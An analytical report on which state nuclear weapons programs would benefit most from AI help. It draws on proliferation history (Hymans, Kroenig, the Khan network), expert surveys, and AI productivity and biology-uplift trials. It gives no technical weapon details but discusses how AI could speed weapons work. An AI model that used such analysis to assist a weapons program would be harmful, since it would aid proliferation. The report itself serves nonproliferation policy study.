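# Which State Nuclear Weapons Programs Would Gain Most from AI Assistance

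## What a nuclear weapons program needs and how to tell what limits it

A nuclear weapons program is a government's organized effort to build nuclear explosives and the means of delivering them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having them. South Africa built a few and later dismantled them. Bleek (2017) counted 31 countries that have at least explored a program since the late 1930s, of which 17 launched one and 10 acquired weapons they could deliver (*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*).

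Governments that started nuclear weapons programs but never produced a weapon faced different problems. Some could not find the skilled people they needed, while others had capable people and used them poorly. AI assistance, meaning help from general-purpose AI models or specialized machine-learning tools with a program's research, engineering or administration, would ease some of these problems but not others. Its value to a particular state depends on what is holding that state back.

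### The stages of a program

A program first has to produce or obtain fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon requires. This is large-scale industrial work. In 2012 the political scientist Jacques Hymans noted in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that analysts generally consider it the hardest step.

People have underestimated the difficulty of weaponization, the work of turning fissile material into a usable weapon, because it is reputed to be the easier part. American intelligence agencies estimated North Korea's plutonium stock, presumed that the rest was simple, and concluded that the country had one or two weapons by the 1990s. Its first test, in 2006, essentially fizzled (Hymans 2012, *Botching the Bomb*).

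Delivery requires aircraft, missiles or submarines that can carry the weapon, along with trained crews and a chain of command. Histories of nuclear programs often count a program as complete before this stage. Hymans dates success from the first successful test or, in rare cases, from when a state fields untested weapons.

States start from different points. A latent nuclear state has no nuclear weapons, but its industry and civilian nuclear sector would let it build them. It could attempt a breakout, a fast move from a civilian or ambiguous program to a weapon. Published figures for "breakout time" usually cover only the production of enough fissile material for one weapon, not weaponization or delivery. Safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, make a secret breakout harder. Mature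 arsenals, at the other extreme, are long-established nuclear forces whose main work is upkeep, replacement and modernization. States with these arsenals passed every stage decades ago but can still run short of people or plants.

### What can run short

Five things can run short: skilled people, management, information, materials and plants, and political will.

Skilled people are the scientists, engineers and technicians who do the work. Even after training them, a country may lose them or find that they oppose the project. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans) describes how many young Yugoslavs studied in leading North American and European laboratories, and how thousands of the country's scientists, engineers and other technical professionals then left for good. When President Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, the talent was no longer available, and some of those who had stayed worked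 to restrain the project. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) distinguishes a country that has too few skills from one whose skills exist but do not reach the employers who need them, and a bomb program can suffer from either problem.

Information comes in two forms. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, gives riding a bicycle and programming a computer as examples. Explicit knowledge about nuclear weapons has leaked for as long as the weapons have existed. The McMahon Act, an American secrecy law of the 1940s, restricted even basic nuclear data but failed to stop the spread, and most of the scientific secrets of the early projects came out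 long ago. Because tacit knowledge travels with people, a shortage of it is hard to distinguish from a shortage of staff.

A weapons program also depends on absorptive capacity, which is an organization's ability to understand outside knowledge or technology and put it to use. Montgomery includes money, capital, organizational maturity and the ability to focus and experiment among its components. A government that lacks this capacity can own a document or a machine and be no closer to a weapon.

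Management means setting goals and deadlines, choosing people, and reviewing results honestly. It depends on state capacity, a government's ability to plan, staff, carry out and review complicated projects. Hymans considers poor management the main cause of failure, arguing that weak institutions let political leaders override their scientists.

The most visible requirements are materials and plants, including uranium, reactors, factories and specialized machinery. Very few states have had a head start on these. Of the 17 projects that Hymans examined, only India's began with ready access to separated fissile material.

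Political will determines whether a program exists. Switzerland, Sweden and Australia all explored the bomb and went no further, which Montgomery attributes largely to the lack of a clear motive. Once a program is under way, lukewarm support may be enough. Several French prime ministers tried to set aside the 1954 decision to build a weapon, but France still tested one in February 1960.

A program is usually short of several of these at once, but one shortage, the binding constraint, sets its pace or outcome, and relieving the others helps little. The idea comes from development economics, where Velasco, Rodrik and Hausmann used it in *Growth Diagnostics* to argue that the same reform can greatly help one country and do nothing for another. Santos and Hani add that inputs can't be judged in isolation, because skill is the binding constraint only when it is scarcer than the inputs it must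 be combined with. They compare Ghana with Thailand, which by 2005 had reached only the level of schooling Ghana had in 2000, yet Thai incomes had soared while Ghana's had stagnated. More schooling did little for Ghana because another constraint was holding it back.

The most useful evidence of what limits a weapons program comes from cases in which one input changed and the others stayed roughly the same. Money is the easiest limit to rule out. Hymans found that the states whose projects failed were on average considerably richer per head at the start than the states that succeeded. Libya clearly lacked something besides equipment, since it bought a complete kit for an enrichment plant and made almost no headway. China allows a comparison within one country. The director of its bomb project shielded the experts from political interference, and the project produced a test in 1964, nine years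 after it began and three years ahead of the target date. China's nuclear submarine project was fully exposed to Mao's Cultural Revolution and stalled. This comparison is imperfect, because China's submarine missiles still took nearly two decades after Mao had gone.

Forecasters tend to rely on whatever they can count, and their forecasts suffer as a result. Most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s had Iran acquiring nuclear weapons by 2000. That date slipped to 2005, then 2010, then 2015. Hymans attributes these errors to tracking hardware and ignoring the quality of management.

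### What the historical record shows

If knowledge and technology were the main obstacles, programs should have become faster and more reliable as both spread. Experts expected this to happen. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little trouble producing bombs.

The opposite happened. Hymans found that at least half of the projects that states launched after 1970 definitively failed, and the successful ones generally took far longer than expected. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, he counts seven states that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched projects from 1970 onward, three succeeded (Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea), in about 17 years on average, and six gave up (Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia,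 Brazil, Iraq and Syria). He left the tenth, Iran, as an open case.

These averages need careful interpretation. The 17-year figure comes from three programs that have little in common: South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. South Africa was quicker than Britain or France, which took six years each. The start and end dates are also matters of judgment. Hymans describes all lists of past programs as quite unreliable. He excludes Argentina because he concluded from his own research that it never had a weapons project, and he counts India's "peaceful" explosive as a success. But he reports that the other lists show the same trend.

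The cause of the slowdown is more disputed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, came into force in 1970, when the slowdown began. Hymans gives it only part of the credit because its inspections and export controls were weak until the 1990s. But the treaty and American alliances may also have contributed by changing which states tried to build a bomb. The early projects mostly belonged to industrial powers, and the later ones mostly to developing countries with weaker institutions. If the most capable states stopped trying, the failure rate would rise even if the task had become easier. The post-1970 average is therefore a poor guide to how long a well-run industrial state would need now.

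*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) collects reviews of Hymans's book and his reply. The reviewers accepted the slowdown but disputed parts of the explanation. Matthew Fuhrmann thought Hymans had dismissed political will too quickly, since the speed of the American project is hard to explain without the Second World War, and Brazil's project may have drifted because the country came to feel safer. Gaurav Kampani put more weight on industrial capacity and skilled manpower. Hymans answered that he had looked only at states with a firm commitment to the bomb, which removes much of the variation in will, but he conceded that some remains. Fuhrmann also objected that the case studies show that management matters but not how much it matters compared with other factors. This objection is harder to answer, and Hymans himself called the measurement of institutions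 a critical bottleneck for the field.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, differs from Hymans. He studied the history of gas centrifuges, machines for enriching uranium, in twenty countries and concluded that even developing countries may now have the technical ability to make nuclear weapons, so policy has to address their reasons for wanting them. The binding constraint is political will for many states on Kemp's account, and management for most states that try on Hymans's. They disagree about how hard the task is, but both accounts imply that technical help, from AI or anyone else, would matter less than its novelty suggests.

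### How much time help can save

Simple arithmetic shows why a powerful tool can have a small effect. The numbers in all the examples from here on are invented, as nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a program would take T years without AI. What sets its length is the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. AI assistance speeds up a share s of that path by a factor k. The rest of the path still takes T(1 − s) years, the assisted part shrinks from Ts to Ts/k, and the new duration is:

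T(1 − s + s/k)

If AI speeds up a fifth of a ten-year program's critical path fivefold (s = 0.2, k = 5), those two years of work shrink to 0.4, the other eight are unchanged, and the program takes 8.4 years. If AI made the same fifth a hundred times faster, the program would take 8.02 years, and no speed-up of that fifth could bring it below 8. Increasing the share of the work that AI speeds up saves far more time. With s at 0.5 and k still at 5, the program takes 6 years.

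The formula can overstate the savings. Large projects run several chains of work at once, and when the longest one shortens, another may become the critical path. Help with work that already has slack saves no time. The formula can also understate the savings, because s is not fixed. As AI models improve, they can take on a larger share of the work.

Economists have found the same pattern on a much larger scale. Jones and Tonetti modeled an economy that automates both production and research, and found that the tasks left to people hold back output even after machines take over most tasks. In their calibration, output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. They fitted the model to historical evidence, and AI may well raise output by more than that, but the bottleneck does not depend on the exact percentages.

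### How much help can change the odds

The time formula assumes that the program will finish, but many did not, so a second calculation estimates the chance of success. Suppose a program needs adequate materials, skill and management, and fails if any one of them is missing. If the three are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances of having each. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on similar reasoning in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Empiricrafting's *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages* describes production in this model as many tasks, with output depending on all of them going right.

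| Invented case | Materials | Skill | Management | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak state | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.5% |
| Weak state with perfect skill | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Weak state with good management | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | about 40% |
| Weak state with both | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 81% |
| Strong state | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 77% |
| Strong state with perfect skill | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 | 85.5% |

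Raising the weak state's skill from 0.5 to the maximum of 1 doubles its chance of success, but only to about one in eleven. Good management with no change in skill raises the chance ninefold, because management starts at 0.1, much further below its maximum.

The strong state has less to learn, and perfect skill raises its chances by only a ninth. But it gains more percentage points than the weak state, about 8.6 against 4.5, because its materials and management let it use nearly all of the extra skill, while the weak state wastes most of what it receives. This fits the history of foreign assistance, in which Hymans found that well-managed projects could use outside help to move much faster, while badly managed ones benefited far less and were sometimes set back.

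The value of help with skill can also change abruptly. Perfect skill adds 4.5 percentage points in the weak state as it stands, but about 40 after a reform of management. A judgment that AI would do little for a particular government therefore holds only while the rest of its program stays the same.

The weakest assumption here is that engineers' skill and the quality of management are independent. Bad managers drive out good engineers and put off others from joining, so the two tend to rise and fall together. A real government could seldom improve one without changing the other.

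### What it means to gain most

On these numbers, the weak state gains more from perfect skill in relative terms, but the strong state gains more in percentage points. The order of the states can also change under other meanings of "gains most".

One measure of gain is time saved. If AI shortens every program by 16%, as in the ten-year example, a state that needs ten years saves more than a year and a half, while a latent nuclear state that needs two years saves less than four months. The measure is meaningless for a program that would never have finished without AI.

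A state that already has a mature arsenal could still gain by improving the quality or reliability of its weapons, or by building more of them. Michael Chase, another reviewer in McAllister and colleagues, suggested that management may matter as much to modernizing existing arsenals as to building first bombs. Hymans agreed, and added that advanced states have always had the greatest capacity to wreak havoc.

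Added danger to others is a separate measure, which depends on who gets the weapon, what they would do with it and how their rivals would respond. It can rise even when a program makes no progress. Hymans argues that exaggerated estimates of nuclear capacity encourage preventive wars, citing the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A rival that believed AI had shortened a program might attack even if the belief was wrong. Jones argues more generally in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to a single link can do great harm. One bad estimate can be enough to start a war, even though a state has to get every link right to build a weapon.

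The measures can rank the invented states differently. Perfect skill raises the weak state's chance of getting a bomb by 4.5 percentage points and the strong state's by about 8.6. If a bomb in the weak state's hands would be three times as dangerous to its neighbors as one in the strong state's, the added danger is 13.5 units from the weak state and about 8.6 from the strong one. The weak state is then the larger worry, even though its chance of success rises less.

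## What AI can offer a state program, and whom such help favors

Nobody has published a measurement of AI's effect on a nuclear weapons program. A government that knew the effect would have good reason to keep it secret, and most known programs ended long before today's AI existed. The available evidence is indirect, consisting of specialists' judgments and experiments in which people used AI for other kinds of work.

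### What specialists expect

In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) put the question to specialists. Their study covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and looks five to ten years ahead. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the US Defense Department agency that works to counter such weapons, sponsored it through a contract with Middlebury College. Bajema and Zarka completed the paper in September 2025, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a nongovernmental organization, published it in January 2026.

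Over a year, the team read the literature, interviewed specialists and used what it learned to write a survey of about 150 questions. Respondents, most of them from the United States and allied countries, could skip questions outside their field. Most of the core nuclear questions drew 20 to 42 answers. The team then held a workshop where people from government, universities and industry discussed the findings and sketched plausible near-term scenarios.

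The experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They expected it to speed up or improve many parts of a program that already has expertise and resources, but to do much less for one that lacks them. For nuclear weapons, Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a program, because producing fissile material still takes plants, money and experienced people. Many of the experts also said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers.

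Some of the obstacles they describe are organizational. Building advanced AI systems takes different expertise from nuclear engineering, and the two groups of specialists rarely work in the same institution. Bureaucratic inertia and poor coordination could delay or prevent efforts to bring them together. Adopting AI is therefore itself a management task, and a government whose nuclear program is limited mainly by poor management would face the same problem when it tried to use AI.

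### Capable states and new ones

Bajema and Zarka give two answers about which states would gain most from AI. In the body of their paper, they report the experts' view that states with strong technical expertise and resources would gain most, especially if they can build their own AI systems around proprietary or classified data. In the appendix, they write that AI may matter more to countries newly pursuing nuclear weapons than to established nuclear powers, which have already optimized their designs.

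These answers conflict only if the well-resourced states are also the established nuclear powers. They often are, as with the United States, but a country can have advanced industry, good engineers and a large research budget without ever having built a weapon. Such a country gains more from AI by both answers, because it can use the help and still has most of the work to do.

Bajema and Zarka also expect AI to be of limited use to states without access to classified data, which describes most newcomers. These states have the most to learn but the least data for training a specialized model. Established powers have the data but less need of it, partly because their designs are finished. But a mature arsenal needs constant upkeep, which AI could still improve.

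The ambiguity of the word "gain" adds to the difficulty. An expert who rates the "impact" of AI could mean relative improvement or a change in percentage points, and the invented weak and strong states ranked differently on the two measures.

### What a survey of this size can show

If 60% of a random sample of 42 experts agreed with a statement, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. With 20 respondents, it would be about 21 points. In both cases, the real share of all experts who agree could be less than half.

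The sample was not random, and the margin of error does not account for this. Bajema and Zarka deliberately favored experts who advise or support government decision-makers. Their answers were informed, but people in such jobs tend to read the same reports and attend the same meetings, so 40 of them may provide far fewer than 40 independent opinions. The published overview of the results also describes agreement with words such as "most" and "many" instead of percentages, so readers can't tell how closely the experts were split on any question.

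Expertise has not guaranteed good forecasts in this field. The officials who kept predicting an Iranian bomb were also specialists. Bajema and Zarka's respondents at least considered more than hardware, and identified organizational capacity as one of the core barriers.

The survey's age matters more, because Bajema and Zarka warned that their assessment could change quickly. They named some developments that would change it, including AI that advances science on its own and AI combined with capable robots. The first of these has partly arrived. Mollick (2026) recounts in *The Organizational AI Gap* that in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and that betting markets had expected a proof in 2035. Nothing comparable has happened in manual work.

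The survey is good evidence of what informed people believed in 2025 and why, but it cannot measure the size of AI's effect. Experiments can test one of the main reasons behind the verdict, the belief that AI helps capable people more than it helps others.

### Who gains from AI at work

In the best-known early trials, by contrast, less skilled workers gained the most. *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, followed 5,172 customer support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies to customers. Agents who had it resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and experienced agents improved the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

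Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the AI model, consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%. On a task the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

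In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser they could consult by text message. They detected no average effect across the 640 owners in the experiment. But owners whose businesses were doing well at the start improved their results by about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. The struggling owners tended to ask for help with harder problems.

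The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. A support agent receives a suggested answer to a question a customer has already asked, and can usually tell at once whether it fits. A business owner has to decide which problem to work on, choose one of several suggestions, spend money on it and wait months to find out whether it was right. Running a weapons program is much more like the owner's work, although many people in a program do bounded tasks like the agent's.

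These trials used models that are now several generations old. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial, which randomly gave AI access to some of 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. Some tasks came from the apprentices' curriculum, and others went beyond it. On the tasks beyond their training, AI raised productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points. Gains tended to be largest on the tasks that apprentices did worst without help, and were generally larger for apprentices who knew more about AI.

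This is the strongest evidence that AI could ease a shortage of trained staff, but it concerns IT tasks, and completing a task with AI is different from learning to do it. *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills*, a 2026 Anthropic study of 52 software developers, reports lower comprehension scores among those who had AI help, except when they used it for explanations instead of handing the work over. Brosch and colleagues found no loss of immediate comprehension. Both results could hold if the effect depends on how people use the tool. For a state trying to build absorptive capacity, how its engineers use AI could matter as much as their access to it.

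Weak workers in these trials are also a poor stand-in for weak states, because a weak state has a weak organization too. The support agents and consultants worked for functioning companies that had hired them, trained them and given them useful work. The experiments changed individual workers' tools and left their organizations unchanged.

The earlier model of success shows that AI can narrow the skill gap between workers while widening the gap between states' chances of success. Suppose AI raises the weak state's skill from 0.5 to 0.7 and the strong state's from 0.9 to 0.95, following the pattern seen among the support agents. With materials at 0.9 and management at 0.1, the weak state's chance of success rises from 4.5% to 6.3%. With materials at 0.95 and management at 0.9, the strong state's chance rises from about 77% to about 81%. The strong state gains more than twice as many percentage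 points, even though AI adds four times as much skill in the weak state.

### Work in a laboratory

Most of the trials so far were done on computers, but a weapons program also needs people who can make equipment work. The best evidence on this skill comes from biology, where researchers worried about biological weapons have tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no human guidance beyond safety training. The researchers had the models' safety filters switched off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the outcome.

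Only 5.2% of the AI group (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group (five people). These numbers are far too small to show that AI made no difference. Participants with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. A modest benefit fits these results best, though a slight harm is possible and a transformative benefit is unlikely. They found no sign that participants gained more or less depending on reasoning ability or earlier experience. But they could test this on only one of the tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether laboratory help favors the strong or the weak.

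On-screen tests of similar subject matter gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Four of the tests had scores from experts who had the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of the models.

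Tacit knowledge explains only part of the gap between these results. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, which also contributed to the gap. Newer models give better advice, so a repeat of the trial today might well show a larger benefit, and the 2025 result is weak evidence for a lasting barrier.

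Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that professional scientists use AI heavily but report getting less help from it in the laboratory.

None of these people were building anything nuclear, and their situation was harder in some ways and easier in others than that of a state program's staff. A program can give its recruits teachers, years of practice and colleagues who notice mistakes, all of which the novices lacked. But it also has to run large plants reliably for years, which is much harder than completing a laboratory task once. The trials support the specialists' belief that hands-on work limits what AI can add, but they do not show by how much or for how long.

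### AI at the end of 2026

How much of a program AI can speed up depends partly on how long a task it can finish unaided. METR, an organization that tests AI models, mainly measures this by the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. If that continued for another year, the time horizon would reach nearly seven working weeks.

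In the formula for time saved, this growth raises s, the share of the critical path that AI speeds up. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and models do worse when success is harder to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

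Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In one of their evaluations, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving fast, but they think the pace of human and organizational change will determine how soon the effects arrive. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years.

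They add that finding a bottleneck should be only the start of the analysis, because people can redesign institutions. Likewise, a government that reorganized its weapons program around AI could gain much more than one that simply handed out the tools, so bottlenecks would slow some states more than others.

Companies show how wide that difference can be. Executives have told Mollick that in almost every firm that adopted AI aggressively, a few two- or three-person teams have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while the firm as a whole has not. These teams finish projects that used to take dozens of people, then run into obstacles from the legal department, other engineers and company politics. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports that most companies have not worked out what to do after giving their staff access to AI. These are executives' impressions, and the hundredfold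 estimate deserves some doubt. Still, the pattern matches Hymans's account of weapons projects, in which small groups of experts did well if someone protected them from interference.

AI can already do some of the missing management, such as drafting plans and tracking schedules, but so far it deals badly with people. Mollick describes an experiment in which Google researchers placed an AI agent on more than 20 teams for five months. The agent did a lot of useful work, but it also shared an unfinished draft that its owner had wanted to keep private, and it bothered senior staff with minor problems. Better models may fix such lapses, but they would not stop political leaders from overruling their own scientists, since those leaders could ignore an AI's advice too.

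### What a state can get hold of

The most capable public models are closed, meaning a company runs them on its own computers and customers use them over the internet. The companies build in safeguards against helping with weapons of mass destruction, and they can close accounts. A weapons program would also have reason to be cautious because its questions would pass through a foreign company's computers.

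Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long ago the best closed models had reached the scores of the best open ones. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The comparison covers only publicly available models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical lag at about four months.

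That 93-day lag hardly matters to a weapons program, since it is less than 2% of the 17 years that successful projects since 1970 have taken on average. Nearly every government can therefore use general-purpose AI that is close to the best on the market, so access does little to explain why one state would gain more than another. Inspectors and intelligence agencies can use the same models, and Allison and Herzog's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* describes a race between technologies that help programs and technologies that expose them.

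States differ more in their ability to build their own models. Bajema and Zarka expect advanced states to build custom systems and poorer ones to rely on public models and off-the-shelf tools, whose mistakes only an expert would catch. A country no longer needs a giant company to build a national model. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained one on public supercomputers and released everything, including the training data. But a general national model gives a government little it could not download. The advantage would come from a specialized model, which needs relevant data and people who can judge its output.

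Both kinds of model run on advanced chips, and training a large model takes far more of them than running an existing one. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips, so a rich government on good terms with Washington can build large data centers more easily than a government under sanctions. A specialized model also needs relevant data, much of which is classified and comes from earlier weapons work, so states with mature arsenals are in the best position to build one.

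## Pakistan and North Korea: what foreign help did for programs that succeeded

Foreign nuclear assistance is the closest precedent for AI assistance, because both bring in knowledge that a program's own people lack. Montgomery cites a count of at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002. Hymans counts three nuclear programs as successes since 1970. Two of them, Pakistan's and North Korea's, received such technology, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was involved in both.

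### How Khan got the plans and sold them

Khan studied metallurgy in West Germany and Belgium. In May 1972, according to a Simon & Schuster history of the nuclear trade, he moved to a suburb of Amsterdam and joined an engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in URENCO. URENCO was a consortium through which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany developed gas centrifuges to make reactor fuel. The three countries had pooled their money because none could afford the work alone.

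In 1974, soon after defeating Pakistan in a war, India exploded a nuclear device. Khan wrote to Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto that year, offering to come home and work for Pakistan. An Acronym Institute article calls Khan a second-rate metallurgist and says he left URENCO in 1976 with stolen centrifuge designs. For the next 25 years he ran the laboratory that enriched Pakistan's uranium. The laboratory was later named after him, and almost nobody outside it checked what he did.

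Pakistan's second source of help was China. Kroenig (2009) describes in *Importing the Bomb* how China supplied fissile material, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986, and how Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant was fully working. He dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990, eight years before its first test.

By then Khan was also selling centrifuge technology. Iran, Libya and North Korea obtained it from Pakistan between 1987 and 2002, and Libya also got a weapon design. Egypt, Iraq and Syria reportedly turned down offers.

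Writers disagree about whether Khan's nuclear sales were a private business. *Nuclear Black Markets*, a study discussed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concludes that Khan acted sometimes as a representative of his government and sometimes as an independent businessman. Kroenig considers the sales state-sponsored by any reasonable definition, because heads of state and army chiefs supported them. A book review in The Washington Post (2006) warns that treating Khan as simply evil makes it easy to overlook flaws in the international system. The details may never come out. Perkovich (2006) notes in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?* that only a few people in Pakistan ever knew the full story and that many of them have died.

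### How borrowed technology can slow a program

Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages. In diffusion, new users gain access to it. In adoption, they put it into production or widespread use. In integration, they change their existing systems to fit it. In stabilization, other governments and institutions react by trying to contain or reverse the spread. A technology can get through the first stage and fail at any of the others, so Montgomery argues that only the net effect matters. He chose the Khan network as his example because diffusion should have worked there if it works anywhere.

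In Pakistan, diffusion was complete once Khan brought the plans home, but adoption went badly. URENCO had already abandoned the design he stole, and the plans were incomplete, partly wrong, and without reasons for the designers' choices. Pakistan's industry was too weak to make everything the design called for, so the program came to depend on a network of foreign suppliers. Integration was also disruptive. Pakistan dropped a simpler design of its own and had to redo its enrichment plans around the stolen one, and the uranium and plutonium teams competed in ways that harmed the program.

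Khan's customers received the same difficult design and had even fewer resources. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how.

In its last stage, the network became a liability to everyone in it, because its discovery exposed the customers' plans along with Pakistan's. The customers used the same parts, so intelligence agencies that learned to recognize one program's orders could recognize the others'. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship whose cargo they had tracked from the factory.

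Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was a success for nonproliferation. He has good evidence that borrowing slowed Pakistan, because Pakistan gave up a simpler project that was already under way. The customers' purchases did not bring them a bomb quickly, but nobody knows how far they would have got without them. Exposure also took a long time. Khan's dealings with Iran began in 1987, and the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* notes that Iran's centrifuge program stayed largely secret until 2002.

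Kemp, quoted by Montgomery, estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete the borrowed design, while simpler home-grown programs took an average of two. Hymans counts 18 years for Pakistan's whole program. If all four extra years delayed the program as a whole, avoiding them would have shortened it to 14 years, a saving of 22%. This figure is probably too high, because it assumes that Pakistan could have matched the average.

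The estimate is part of Kemp's wider argument that centrifuges are no longer hard to develop. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his team had interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries and concluded that technology had stopped being a real barrier by the end of the 1980s. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources. He thinks running a research and development program is still hard, but he named only Libya and possibly Iraq as states whose own institutions seem to have held them back.

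Earlier analysts were less sure that a country could do without help. Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, judged in an early report published by the National Security Archive that a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly develop a centrifuge plant but would need foreign assistance to do it quickly. Kemp could look back at what countries actually did. But some countries that developed centrifuges independently, such as Italy and Sweden, had much stronger industries than Pakistan, which may explain part of the gap between two years and six.

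### Statistical evidence that help works

Kroenig studied a wider set of cases than Montgomery and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He listed the countries that received sensitive nuclear assistance between 1945 and 2000. He counted help with designing or building weapons, supplies of weapons-grade material in significant quantities, and help with plants that could produce such material, but not research reactors, scientific exchanges or missiles. The twelve recipients were China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in that period, and three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received such help.

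Kroenig then followed 156 countries year by year with a Cox proportional-hazards model, which estimates how much a factor multiplies the chance of an event in a given year for countries where it has not yet happened. His model also controlled for income, industry, military rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, type of government and openness to trade. He repeated the analysis on the 18 countries that had weapons programs.

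| Factor | Effect on yearly chance of acquiring weapons, 156 countries | Same effect, 18 countries with programs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive nuclear assistance | about 8 times | about 4.4 times |
| Industrial capacity | about 31 times | about 26 times |

Industrial capacity here means that a country makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity.

The eightfold increase is from a very low base. Nine acquisitions in 5,901 country-years is a chance of about 0.15% a year, and eight times that is 1.2%. Industry also mattered more than assistance. On Kroenig's estimates, an industrial country without assistance was nearly four times as likely to acquire weapons in a given year as an otherwise similar non-industrial country that received it, and six times as likely among countries with programs.

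These estimates are very uncertain. For the 18 countries with programs, Kroenig's standard error implies that the true effect of assistance could plausibly be anything from 1.1 to 17 times. The result stayed statistically significant when he removed China, Israel or Pakistan, but not when he removed any two of them. The list of countries that received help also involves judgment. Egypt is on it because of French help in 1980, yet Kroenig also cites Egypt as a country that made no progress because it could not find a substantial supplier.

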